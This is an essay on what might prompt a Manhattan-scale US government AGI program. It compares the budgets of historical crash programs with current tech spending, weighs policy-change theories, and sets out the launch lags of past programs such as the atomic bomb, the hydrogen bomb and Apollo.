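# What would trigger a Manhattan-scale government AGI project, and how likely is one?

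## What would count as a Manhattan-scale state AGI effort?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across essentially all cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it, and some forecasts use narrower definitions. The organizations closest to building it are the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They are private businesses and mostly decide for themselves what to train and when.

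The Manhattan Project was the United States government's program, from 1942 to 1946, to build the atomic bomb. People who want or expect the government to take charge of AGI now usually compare such an effort to it. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress called for an AGI program on the same model. The Department of Energy has likened AI to the Manhattan Project several times, as Berg and Ho (2025) observe in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, and has promised to help it succeed. The comparison can therefore refer to anything from a federal takeover to an offer of federal assistance. This section uses the more demanding sense, which involves mobilization, a government's move from supporting or overseeing AI development to directing large resources at it as a national priority.

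Berg and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI, define such a project by three features. The government starts it. The government also consolidates the private sector's AI resources, above all computing power. The third feature, which is the easiest to measure, is that investment in that computing power reaches about the share of gross domestic product (GDP) that the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program took at its peak.

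### How big the two programs were

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to Stine's Congressional Research Service study, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). Prices have risen by roughly half since 2008, so that is a little over $30 billion today. The original estimate, for 1942 to 1944, was about $148 million. The project spent $939 million in 1944 alone, more than two-fifths of the total, according to official accounts reproduced in a reader's comment under Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). In its peak year, the project accounted for 1 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of GDP.

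Apollo's cost is harder to establish. Stine gives $19.4 billion for 1960 to 1973, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $25.8 billion, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Part of the gap arises because the higher figure includes $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overhead. The rest comes from adjusting to a later year's prices and from the choice of index, since the Planetary Society uses NASA's own measure of aerospace costs. Comparing shares of GDP avoids most of these problems. On Stine's figures, Apollo also peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, though it took a larger share of the federal budget (2.2 percent) and ran for 14 fiscal years, compared with five for the Manhattan Project. Berg and Ho use 0.8 percent for the Apollo years, but that figure covers all of NASA.

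Both programs employed very large numbers of people. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, found in a once-secret personnel report that the Manhattan Project had 125,310 workers at its peak in June 1944. Most of them built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the bomb's fuel. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapon, accounted for a couple of thousand at most. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* rounds the peak to 130,000 and compares the project's plants and payroll to those of the American automobile industry at the time. Allowing for high turnover, Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, roughly one American in 250. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* gives a total of more than 500,000 over five years.

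Apollo had a larger workforce at any one time. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, part of a NASA history, reports that the number of contractor employees rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, while NASA's own staff grew from 10,000 to 36,000 by 1966. Contractors outnumbered civil servants by about ten to one. So a program can belong to the state even if most of its workers are not state employees.

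### The same share of today's economy

When Berg and Ho applied the 0.4 percent share to the American economy in mid-2025, they got about $122 billion a year, which implies a GDP of $30.5 trillion. The economy has grown since. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), put real growth in that quarter at an annual rate of 4.3 percent. Suppose that GDP now stands at about $32.5 trillion:

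0.004 × $32.5 trillion = $130 billion a year.

The estimate is rough, mostly because Stine rounded the share. A true peak of 0.35 percent would give $114 billion, and 0.45 percent would give $146 billion.

Four companies together plan to spend more than five times as much this year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tallied their 2026 capital spending forecasts as of the end of October: $220 billion at Amazon, $195 to $205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135 to $145 billion at Meta. The total is $720 to $740 billion, or more than 2 percent of American GDP. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) reports the same range. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each plan to spend more than the Manhattan Project did in its peak year, scaled up to today's economy. Meta may too, but the margin is too small to be sure. Google's parent,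 Alphabet, spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter alone (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*), more than the entire atomic bomb program cost in today's prices.

The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' AI effort. Some of their capital spending is not on AI, some is outside the United States, and much of the equipment serves paying customers and will never train a frontier model. Still, most of the third-quarter money went on chips and server sites, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting. Even if only half of the year's total was related to AI, it would be almost three times the Manhattan figure. Berg and Ho noted in 2025 that an annual budget of $244 billion, their figure for all of NASA at its peak, was about what American companies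 would be spending on Nvidia's AI hardware anyway if the trend held.

In 1944 no private firm was going to spend 0.4 percent of GDP on an unproven weapon, so the size of the budget was good evidence that the government was in charge. Budget size is no longer good evidence of this, because a federal AI program with a Manhattan-sized budget would be less than a fifth as large as what four companies already plan to spend. The construction sites alone would not show whether a project was federal or private.

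The wartime program had a single command with first claim on the nation's resources, which today's companies lack. Its priority rating put its orders ahead of other buyers'. In February 1944, congressional leaders who knew next to nothing about the project gave it what Stine describes as essentially a "blank check." The frontier labs and their backers, by contrast, are rivals, and the available chips are divided among them. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling those chips under one organization would multiply the computing power of the largest project by four or five, and would probably bring forward the growth of training runs by about a year. That gain would require no new money. If a state project cannot be identified by its size, it has to be identified by whether the state directs and controls it.

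### Degrees of state involvement

Governments can be involved in AI development in many ways short of running it. The table ranks forms of government involvement from least to most extensive, with the two questions that matter most for control.

| Form of involvement | What the government does | Who decides when development starts and stops? | Who can deploy the finished model? |
|---|---|---|---|
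| Voluntary testing | Examines models that a company chooses to show it | The company | The company |
| Contracts | Buys the use of a model, or commissions one | Usually the company | The company, and the government if it buys a copy |
| Subsidies | Offers grants, loans, land or power | The company | The company |
| Equity stakes | Buys shares in a lab | The company, unless the shares bring control | The company, unless the shares bring control |
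| Soft nationalization | Gains growing control through contracts, rules and security demands, without a change of ownership | Increasingly the government | The company, within tighter limits |
| Government-led consortium | Coordinates two or more labs in one central project | The government | The government |
| State laboratory | Builds the model in a lab that it owns or runs | The government | The government |

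Soft nationalization is the hardest of these to identify because it has no clear start date. Officials might begin by placing permanent inspectors inside the labs, as the nuclear regulator does at power plants. Later they might require a license for training runs above a certain size, vet the customers who can use a model, or ask for seats on a lab's board. Analysts who expect this path argue that these powers together would satisfy nearly every national security concern, so Washington would have little reason to start a legal and political fight over the ownership of some of the world's largest companies. That seems a reasonable guess about incentives. If it is right, the government could gain a great deal of control without any announcement that people would compare to the Manhattan Project.

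*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, a report by Anderson-Samways and Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, defines the upper rungs more firmly. Its categories could not overlap because participants in a workshop Anderson-Samways and Delaney ran were estimating the chance of a government-led project, which they put at 34 percent under certain conditions. A consortium is any centralized project in which the government coordinates two or more labs, whoever owns them. A government lab is one in which an agency owns a majority stake, or in which officials make up most of the management or the board. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons lab, qualifies because the Department of Energy owns it, even though a private partner operates it.

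The scheme also has two coercive routes. In a nationalization, work begins at a private lab, and the government moves it to its own lab before the model is finished. Under legal compulsion, the work stays at the private lab, but the government forces the company to do it, for instance with the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to put national defense orders first. Compulsion and contracting can look alike from outside. Anderson-Samways and Delaney count a project as contracting if the company entered the original contract willingly, even if the government later orders the company to put that contract ahead of its other work.

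### The two-part test

Under the IAPS definition, a project is state-led, whatever its form, only if the government decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model, and also acquires the finished model so that it can decide whether and how to deploy it.

The first condition requires only formal authority over starting and stopping the work; officials need not choose the training data or supervise the engineers. The second requires that the government be able to use its own copy of the model as it sees fit, though a contractor may keep a copy too. Regulating what the company does with the model would not be enough.

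Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe two arrangements that would not count as state-led projects. In the first, the White House receives a daily report on a leading company's training run, and the president can force the company to stop if safety or security breaks down. The president never steps in, and the company finishes the model and deploys it. This example fails because the government never acquires the model, regardless of whether the president intervenes. In the second, the government has no part in the training, but the law requires companies to hand over a copy of any model with certain militarily important features. This example fails because the government has no say over the model's development. An arrangement that combined the two could count.

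Anderson-Samways and Delaney require government control of both development and deployment because the risks of AI can arise in either, and a government that controls only one has limited influence over the other. Buying a powerful model after a company has built it does not qualify, and neither does heavy regulation. A president with the power to halt every frontier training run in the country would have enormous influence over AGI but still would not be leading a project. A government can therefore be actively involved in AGI without meeting this definition.

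The test also doesn't follow the order of the ladder. Contracts sit near the bottom, but a single contract that reserved the start and stop decisions to the Pentagon and gave it a copy of the model would pass, while years of accumulating rules and inspections might not. Anyone who watches only for the seizure of a lab or a new Los Alamos could miss an effort set up by contract.

The IAPS forecast concerns AIR-10, a system that would make teams working on AI algorithms and new designs ten times faster, so that they could do in one week about what would take ten weeks without recent AI. This threshold is narrower than AGI. A system might reach it while remaining poor at many other kinds of cognitive work, so a government could acquire the first AIR-10 without having AGI, at least for a while.

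The test does not consider size, so one modest contract with one lab could meet both conditions while otherwise barely resembling the Manhattan Project. In a Manhattan-scale effort, the government would control when development starts and stops, acquire the result, and back the work with something like $130 billion a year or equivalent control over the country's chips and power. A federal program that spent the full $130 billion on data centers but let the frontier labs train whatever they liked in them would be a very large subsidy rather than a Manhattan-scale project, because the government would not control development.

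## How do shocks lead governments to act?

A Manhattan-scale effort would be a large, abrupt change in federal policy. Governments seldom make such changes, even when most officials agree that something is wrong. Political scientists have tried to explain the exceptions since at least the 1980s, and three of their theories bear on AGI. John Kingdon studied how problems and proposals come together, and Thomas Birkland the politics that follow disasters. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed punctuated equilibrium theory, in which policy stays nearly fixed for long periods and then changes in large, sudden steps.

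### Problems, proposals and politics

Kingdon thought that the solution often came before the problem, whereas in the textbook picture of policymaking, officials notice a problem, look for a solution and then adopt it. He built on the "garbage can" model, a 1972 theory of how organizations decide. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that in this theory, problems, solutions, participants and opportunities to decide often exist independently and combine unpredictably.

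Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (2013), first published in 1984, applies the idea to government by describing three separate streams. The problem stream contains conditions that officials have come to believe need action, perhaps because of a major event or complaints about an existing program. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years without any sign that anyone in power wants them. The politics stream includes elections, changes of administration and shifts in the public mood. Policy changes when someone joins all three during a policy window, a short period when a recognized problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide.

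In a survey of research on the framework, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis say it suits problems that people can think about in more than one way. AI is such a problem. The same model can look like a commercial product, a military asset or a public danger, and each view suggests different remedies and puts different officials in charge.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) observe that many policy windows open, but most close before anyone exploits them. Attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch, they note, so specialists may have to prepare solutions in advance. Commons Library's *Resources assessing and opening policy windows*, a guide for campaigners, recommends that advocates have a proposal ready and attach it to the problem, because research that only defines a problem is less likely to succeed.

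If that is right, existing plans are good evidence of what an AI crisis might produce. They include the 2024 commission's call for a Manhattan-style program and proposals to license and inspect the labs. In an emergency, officials would probably choose among these plans because they would have little time to write new ones.

### What makes an event focusing

People who imagine a government rushing into an AGI program usually expect a sudden alarm to trigger it, as the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite did in 1957 for the American space program. Political scientists call such an alarm a focusing event. Birkland (2018) argues that Kingdon's original concept was too broad, and that later researchers kept only the part about a sudden, unpredictable event that "bowls over everything on the agenda." In this narrower sense, a focusing event is also fairly rare, it does harm or shows that worse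 harm is possible, and officials and the public learn of it at about the same time.

The last condition excludes some events that could matter a great deal for AGI. A secret intelligence report that a rival was close to building it might terrify the president, but the public would not know, so officials could act quietly or do nothing with little outside pressure. When a rival releases a strong model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025, everyone learns of it at once, but it causes no visible injury, so people have to be persuaded that it is alarming. A cyberattack in which an AI system shut down hospitals would meet every condition.

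Birkland's *After Disaster* compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field, as *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) found for natural disasters and industrial accidents. But getting an issue onto the agenda is much easier than changing the law. Congress can hold hearings on an accident within weeks and then pass no legislation.

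Disasters also mobilize people who want to keep things as they are. Birkland found that after an event, some groups try to expand the issue while others try to contain it, and that the outcome depends on the type of event and on who is already active in the field. An oil spill, unlike a hurricane, involves an industry with a strong interest in presenting it as an isolated mistake. AI incidents look more like oil spills. The company whose system caused the harm will often hold the best technical evidence of what happened, which helps it argue that its own repairs are enough.

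### Why policy stays still and then jumps

Baumgartner and Jones argue that long periods of stable policy depend partly on a policy image, the accepted way of understanding an issue, and on the venue, the committee or agency with authority over it. A new image can weaken the old venue's claim to the issue. Baumgartner (2012) explains that when rival venues then try to take control, they strengthen the new image, and the process snowballs. For example, if officials came to regard frontier AI mainly as a weapon, the defense and intelligence committees would have a stronger claim to it, and their hearings would encourage others to see it as a weapon too.

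Baumgartner and Jones later traced sudden changes to two kinds of friction, which *Explaining Punctuations* (2013) calls cognitive and institutional. Cognitive friction comes from limited attention. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) argues that policymakers have more information than they can use and tend to fix on one indicator, neglecting the rest until they no longer can. In its example, policymakers treated plentiful evidence of problems at Abu Ghraib, an American prison in Iraq, as irrelevant until photographs of abused prisoners appeared.

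Institutional friction arises because many people must agree before a government can act. An American law normally needs both houses of Congress and the president, and opponents can block it at many points. Jones and Baumgartner argue that this resistance can weaken as the case for action grows, since former opponents may join the winning side and push for more than the original problem would justify. As a result, governments respond very little to weak signals and disproportionately to strong ones.

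Social Security shows the pattern over a decade. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) recounts that the program covered only 6 percent of the elderly in 1940. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman urged reform, advisory commissions supported it, and members of Congress introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. Congress made only two minor adjustments before 1950, when it raised benefits by 77 percent and greatly widened coverage. Real spending on the program grew 3 percent in the fiscal year before the law, 25 percent in the next and 37 percent in the one after that. The paper names no disaster that set off the change. The case also fits poorly with a simple reading of Kingdon, because reformers had a recognized problem, detailed proposals and presidential support for years before the 1950 law.

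### The evidence from budgets

One case cannot show that governments usually behave this way, so Jones and Baumgartner turned to budgets, which record thousands of decisions in the same unit. If officials adjusted spending in proportion to many separate pressures, the yearly changes would form a bell curve, or normal distribution. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent influences tends toward a bell curve, even if the individual influences don't follow one, as long as no single influence dominates.

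The actual distribution has a tall peak, because most budgets barely change, and fat tails, because a few change enormously. Kurtosis measures this shape. For n observations x with mean μ, it is:

kurtosis = [Σ(x − μ)⁴ / n] ÷ [Σ(x − μ)² / n]²

The fourth power makes extreme values count very heavily. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Jones and colleagues calculated a kurtosis of 85.29 for 3,024 inflation-adjusted yearly percentage changes in federal budget authority across spending categories from fiscal 1947 to 2000. Budget authority is the legal permission to commit money. The table compares that kurtosis with some of their other results.

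| What was changing | Period | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Federal budget authority | 1947–2000 | 85.29 |
| Total federal outlays | 1800–1994 | 59.55 |
| Topics of House hearings | 1946–99 | 29.28 |
| Topics of new statutes | 1948–98 | 23.81 |
| Topics of executive orders | 1945–2000 | 9.75 |
| Dow Jones daily returns | 1896–1996 | 7.63 |
| House election swings | 1898–1992 | 3.67 |
| Normal distribution | – | 3.00 |

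Suppose budget changes followed a bell curve centered on the typical program's growth of about 4 percent a year, with the spread of 30 percentage points that Jones and Baumgartner used for comparison. A rise of more than 124 percent in one year would then happen about once in 30,000 cases, so a set of 3,024 would probably contain none. The fat tails of the real budgets included changes so large that Jones and colleagues removed everything above 1,000 percent before calculating kurtosis, so that a handful of cases would not determine the result.

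The order of the results roughly fits the friction theory. Elections and markets, where nobody has to negotiate an agreement, come closest to the normal curve, and budgets are furthest from it. But hearings score higher than statutes, although a hearing is far easier to arrange than a law, and executive orders score surprisingly low. When Jones and colleagues fitted probability curves to the data, statutes were more punctuated than hearings, with executive orders just behind statutes. The 9.75 for executive orders is therefore weak evidence that a president acting alone changes policy smoothly. The difference between presidential and congressional action matters for an AGI project because a president might order some kinds of control over the labs, but Congress would have to appropriate $130 billion a year.

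The same data show that governments enter new areas more abruptly than they leave old ones. Large increases are more common than large cuts, perhaps because the people who benefit from a program can slow its decline.

Later work has mostly supported the general pattern. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, found that budget changes follow a common distribution in many Western democracies, and Baumgartner (2009) reported that within each country studied, the institutions with higher decision costs had higher kurtosis. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* (2014) called the fat tails "highly robust." Researchers still disagree about the best way to measure them, a dispute that Workman and Thomas (2024) take up.

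None of this evidence is enough to calculate the odds of a new Manhattan Project. The budget figures are percentage changes, so a small program that triples counts as much as a large one that triples. They show that governments make sudden changes far more often than a bell curve would predict, but very few of those changes came close to 0.4 percent of GDP.

### A simple threshold model

The friction theory can be reduced to a few lines of arithmetic. Call the difference between what conditions demand and what current policy provides the gap. Each month, new pressure adds to it:

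gap this month = gap last month + new pressure

Policy does not change while the gap is below a threshold. Once the gap reaches the threshold, policy changes enough to close it, and the gap starts building again from zero. The threshold represents everything that makes action difficult, including inattention, organized opposition and the need for votes.

Suppose that pressure rises by 1 unit a month, and that policy changes only when the gap between pressure and policy reaches 10 units. Policy stays the same for nine months, then moves by 10 units in the tenth. Pressure rose by the same 1 unit in the tenth month as in every month before it, so policy can jump without a dramatic event in that month's news.

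A shock can still change the timing and size of the jump. It can add pressure by convincing people that the problem is worse than they thought. It can also lower the threshold by making opponents give way or by freeing time on a crowded agenda. The next table shows variations on the example.

| What happens | When policy moves | Size of the step |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | Month 10 | 10 |
| A shock adds 4 units in month 1 | Month 6 | 10 |
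| The same shock comes in month 7 | Month 7 | 11 |
| The threshold falls to 6 in month 3 and stays there | Month 6 | 6 |
| The threshold falls to 6 in months 3 and 4 only | Month 10 | 10 |

The 4-unit shock seems to fail in month 1, because policy doesn't change for another five months. In month 7 it changes policy immediately. An observer would probably call the later shock more serious, but the two are identical and differ only in how much pressure had built up beforehand. The last row shows a missed policy window. The threshold for action was lower than usual for two months, but pressure was still too low to reach it, and by the time pressure had risen enough, the threshold had gone back up.

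A ready proposal can be added to the friction model as a factor that lowers the threshold for action. Officials need much stronger pressure to act if they have to design a program, choose an agency to run it and find the money all at once than if a bill already specifies all three. This is one way to combine Kingdon's theory with the model, though Jones and Baumgartner do not include proposals in their version.

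Their simulation is more realistic in other ways. It draws random signals from a normal distribution for a million periods, and it can allow a partial response below the threshold and carry the unanswered part forward. Signals can also point in the opposite direction, so accumulated pressure sometimes disappears before anyone acts on it. With a high threshold and a partial response of 40 percent, signals with a kurtosis of 3 produced policy changes with a kurtosis of about 371. When they removed the friction, the kurtosis of policy changes fell back to 3.

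Jones and Baumgartner conclude that outside events alone cannot explain the fat tails. A specific event may well have caused a given jump, but the overall pattern depends on how governments process information. This inference depends on the assumption that the incoming signals, taken together, resemble a bell curve. If a government faced one overwhelming threat, such as a world war, instead of many small pressures, its sudden changes might simply match sudden changes in the world.

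Bandwagons and fads could explain the fat tails instead of friction, since each person who joins makes the next more likely to follow. Jones and Baumgartner, in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, attribute most of the pattern to institutions, but Jones and colleagues concede that their method has trouble separating friction from bandwagons. If friction is the cause, an AGI project should follow years of blocked bills and unanswered warnings, as the Social Security reform did, but a bandwagon could start with much less notice.

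### How much they can predict

All three theories are better at explaining a jump in policy afterward than at forecasting one. Because nobody can measure the gap or the threshold directly, people can easily explain either a jump or the lack of one by assuming whatever pressure or threshold fits the outcome. Jones and colleagues compare policy changes to earthquakes, whose overall frequency follows a regular pattern although nobody can yet predict a particular one.

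Kingdon's framework is also hard to test. Howlett, McConnell and Perl warn in *Kingdon à la Carte* that treating a metaphor such as the streams as a model can make it harder to develop testable theories. Cairney (2017) complains in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that most scholars apply the framework superficially, without connecting its concepts to their results. A researcher who already knows that a law passed can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favorable political moment to go with it. A proper test would also have to count the times when all three were present and no law passed, as in the 1940s.

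Even so, the threshold model is useful for forecasting because it implies that a long period without federal action is weak evidence that there will be none. In the worked example, someone extrapolating from the record would be most confident of continued inaction in month nine, just before the jump. Quiet years don't prove that pressure is building either, because it may be falling.

The theories are least helpful in predicting which policy a shock will produce. This year's security incidents, for example, could strengthen the case for a state project, for stricter inspection of private labs, or for a halt to the most dangerous training. A rival's progress would push more clearly toward a race, but it could also lead to tighter export controls or larger subsidies. The choice would depend heavily on what plans officials already had and who was ready to argue for them when the opportunity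 came.

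## How long after the trigger did past crash programs start?

Historians can date past jumps in policy, although political scientists can seldom predict when one will happen. The launch lag is the time from a triggering event to a decision, to funding, and to a program working at full scale. These three milestones can be years apart. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb four months after he announced that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, and the United States first tested a hydrogen bomb almost three years after his order.

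The table shows each delay in calendar months from the trigger. The two atomic bomb programs each appear twice because the delay depends heavily on which event counts as the trigger.

| Program | Trigger | First official step | Top-level decision | Large money | Full operation | Months from trigger to decision / money / full operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic bomb, from fission | Jan 1939: news reaches American physicists | Oct 1939: Uranium Committee | Jan 1942: Roosevelt approves production | Dec 1942: $500 million | Sept 1944: first production reactor | 36 / 47 / 68 |
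| US atomic bomb, from the MAUD report | July 1941: British scientists call a bomb feasible | Oct 1941: Roosevelt orders faster research | Jan 1942 | Dec 1942 | Sept 1944 | 6 / 17 / 38 |
| Soviet atomic bomb, from intelligence | Sept 1941: spy reports British decision | Sept 1942: order to resume research | Aug 1945: Special Committee | From Aug 1945: separate budget | Autumn 1948: first production reactor works properly | 47 / 47 / about 85 |
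| Soviet atomic bomb, from Hiroshima | Aug 1945 | Aug 1945: Special Committee | Aug 1945 | From Aug 1945 | Autumn 1948 | Under 1 / under 1 / about 38 |
| US hydrogen bomb | Sept 1949: Truman announces Soviet test | Oct 1949: advisers meet | Jan 1950: Truman's order | March 1950: secret all-out order | Nov 1952: first full-scale test | 4 / 6 / 38 |
| ARPA, NASA and the education act | Oct 1957: Sputnik | Oct 1957: request for an Army satellite launch | Feb 1958: ARPA; July: NASA law; Sept: education law | Oct 1958: $340 million for NASA | Oct 1958: NASA opens | 4 to 11 / 12 / 12 |
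| Apollo | April 1961: Gagarin orbits Earth | April 1961: Kennedy asks for options | May 1961: speech to Congress | Summer 1961: larger NASA budget | About 1965: contractor workforce in the hundreds of thousands | 1 / 4 / about 50 |
| Operation Warp Speed | Jan 2020: new coronavirus identified | Jan 2020: public health emergency | May 2020: program announced | May 2020: billion-dollar vaccine contracts | July 2020: large vaccine trials | 4 / 4 / 6 |
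| Strategic Computing Initiative | Oct 1981: Japan presents its Fifth Generation project | 1982–83: Pentagon planning | Oct 1983: plan published | Fiscal 1984 | No clear date | 24 / 24 / – |

The decision dates are easier to compare than the dates of full operation, because a working reactor, a test explosion and a newly opened agency are very different achievements.

### The atomic bomb, step by step

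Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938, and Niels Bohr reported their result at a conference in Washington on January 26, 1939. Refugee physicists in America quickly saw that Hitler might use the discovery to build a bomb. Leo Szilard helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt in August, but the economist Alexander Sachs, who was to deliver the letter, did not get a meeting until October 11. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), the Department of Energy's official history, Roosevelt was noncommittal that day and worried about the cost. Sachs won him over at breakfast the next morning.

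Sachs got a committee, which met within ten days under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards. The government made its first payment for fission research, $6,000, in February 1940. For two years after Einstein's letter, which is often remembered as the start of the Manhattan Project, universities did most of the work and private foundations paid for most of it.

Roosevelt had little reason to spend more, because nobody yet knew how to make a bomb. In 1939 Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". The reactor he and Szilard were planning might power a ship but would be far too big to drop from an aircraft. A bomb would probably need uranium-235, which makes up one part in 140 of natural uranium. The best laboratory instrument of 1940 would have taken 27,000 years to separate a single gram. Without enriched samples, physicists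 couldn't run the experiments that would show whether a bomb would explode.

In June 1940, as France was falling, the science administrator Vannevar Bush met with Roosevelt for less than ten minutes and got approval for a National Defense Research Committee. The committee, which Bush headed, absorbed the Uranium Committee. Bush could now reach the president, but he wanted evidence that uranium would matter in the coming war, and he found none in two reviews by the National Academy of Sciences in May and July 1941. According to the May review, a bomb would not be ready until 1945 or later.

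Days after the second review, Bush received a draft report from the MAUD Committee, a British group studying nuclear weapons. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. But when Marcus Oliphant, one of the British physicists, visited the United States in August, he found that Briggs had not shown the report to his own committee, according to Y-12's *Vannevar Bush and Ernest Lawrence*. James Conant, Bush's deputy, had wanted to shelve uranium work until after the war. By September he was saying that nothing would come of it without an all-out effort, as quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014).

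Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on October 9, 1941. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible and to find out whether a bomb could be built and at what cost. Bush could discuss construction with the Army but had to come back to Roosevelt before going beyond research and development. This was narrower than the decision to build the bomb that many accounts describe.

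A third academy review then confirmed that a bomb was feasible and estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50 to $100 million. Bush forwarded the review to Roosevelt on November 27, ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt returned it with a handwritten "OK" on January 19, 53 days after Bush sent it. When Bush reported again in March 1942 that a bomb might be possible by 1944, Roosevelt replied in two days that time was "very much of the essence."

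There was still no large construction program. In May, Bush's scientists could not tell which of four ways of making bomb fuel would work, so they recommended pursuing all four. In June, Roosevelt gave the construction to the Army, which set up the Manhattan Engineer District on August 13. Its first commander, Colonel James Marshall, delayed buying a Tennessee site that the scientists wanted immediately. Leslie Groves took charge of the project on September 17, and within two days he had secured a higher priority rating for materials and moved to acquire the site. On December 1, he told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. Fermi achieved the first sustained chain reaction the next day. Roosevelt approved the full plans, with $500 million in funding, on December 28.

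The Department of Energy concludes that no single decision created the project, so any one figure for the lag is a little artificial. Scientists took most of the 36 months between the discovery of fission and Roosevelt's approval to find out whether a bomb was possible. Once scientists whom Bush trusted told him it was, Roosevelt approved production within six months.

### The Soviet program started twice

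Soviet leaders had a warning at least as good as Einstein's letter. In September 1941 a spy in London confirmed that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to Carnegie Corporation (1995). But Germany had invaded in June, and most Soviet nuclear research had stopped. Igor Kurchatov, who would later lead the bomb program, was protecting ships of the Black Sea Fleet from magnetic mines. The New York Review of Books notes that Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, also suspected that the British material was planted.

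A year later, on September 28, 1942, the State Defense Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and report on whether a bomb was possible. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, treat this as the strategic decision that saved the country. They write for the institute that Kurchatov founded, and their own figures suggest a much smaller commitment. In 1944, Kurchatov's laboratory had 100 people, including support staff, and a budget of 4 million rubles. That September, he complained to Beria that the situation was "completely unsatisfactory" and that the work had no unified leadership, and Beria took over in December.

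The second crash program, the Soviet Union's, started two weeks after Hiroshima. Truman had told Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon, and Stalin privately told his advisers to hurry Kurchatov up, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014). On August 20, Stalin signed an edict that put research, uranium mining, factories and bomb production under a Special Committee chaired by Beria. The edict gave the committee its own account at the state bank and ten days to name the institutes and factories it wanted, and barred everyone else from interfering with the work or asking about it (Soviet State Defense Committee, 1945). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949.

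Germany surrendered three months before Hiroshima, so in August 1945 Stalin could spare people and materials that he could not have spared in 1942. The timing of his decision therefore doesn't quite show that governments ignore reports and respond to demonstrations. The war sped up the American decision and delayed the Soviet one, probably because German armies were fighting inside the Soviet Union while American industry was out of Germany's reach.

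### A four-month decision against expert advice

The hydrogen bomb better shows what a rival's success can do on its own, because the United States was at peace when Truman decided to pursue it. American physicists had discussed a fusion weapon since 1942, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* describes little support for one in the years after the war. Truman announced the Soviet atomic test on September 23, 1949. He had apparently not heard of the idea of a fusion weapon until early October, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*.

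Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's atomic energy committee, and the physicist Edward Teller pressed for a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of government advisers led by the former Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, met on October 29 and 30 and unanimously recommended against developing it. Three of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission agreed. The commission normally settled questions about new weapons itself after consulting the Defense Department, but a document in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* shows that it considered this one too far-reaching for that process.

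Truman complained that the military was rushing him, though History Today doubts that he ever seriously considered refusing. On January 31, 1950, he announced that he had told the commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. According to the New York Review of Books, newspapers recognized at once that the decision was bigger than its mild wording suggested, and in early March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

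Nobody had a workable design for a hydrogen bomb when Truman ordered work on one in 1950. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one in 1951. So a government does not always wait for proof of feasibility, though Roosevelt largely did. By 1950 the United States already had a commission, a weapons laboratory and fuel plants, so Truman could order a risky project without first creating an organization to run it. He also knew that the atomic bomb had looked doubtful in 1939 and had then worked.

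### Sputnik, step by step

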